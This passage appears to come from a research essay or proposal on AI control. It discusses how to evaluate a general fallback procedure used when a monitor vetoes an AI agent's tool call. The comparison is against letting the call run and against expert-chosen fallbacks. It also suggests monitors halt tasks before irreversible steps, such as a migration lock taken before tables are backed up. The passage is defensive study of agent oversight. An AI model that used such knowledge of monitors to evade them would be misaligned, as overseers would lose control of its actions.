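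They would compare the resulting harm with the harm from two alternatives: letting the vetoed call run, and using the fallback that an expert on that system would choose. If the procedure did nearly as well as the experts' fallbacks when the tools were unfamiliar, that would be good evidence that a general fallback can work. If it did well only where engineers had written special recovery code, agents doing digital work would need a separate fallback for each kind of system.

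The experts might also find steps after which no fallback is acceptable. A monitor would then have to stop the task before such a step. In the migration, the monitor could refuse the lock at step one until the agent had saved a copy of both tables.
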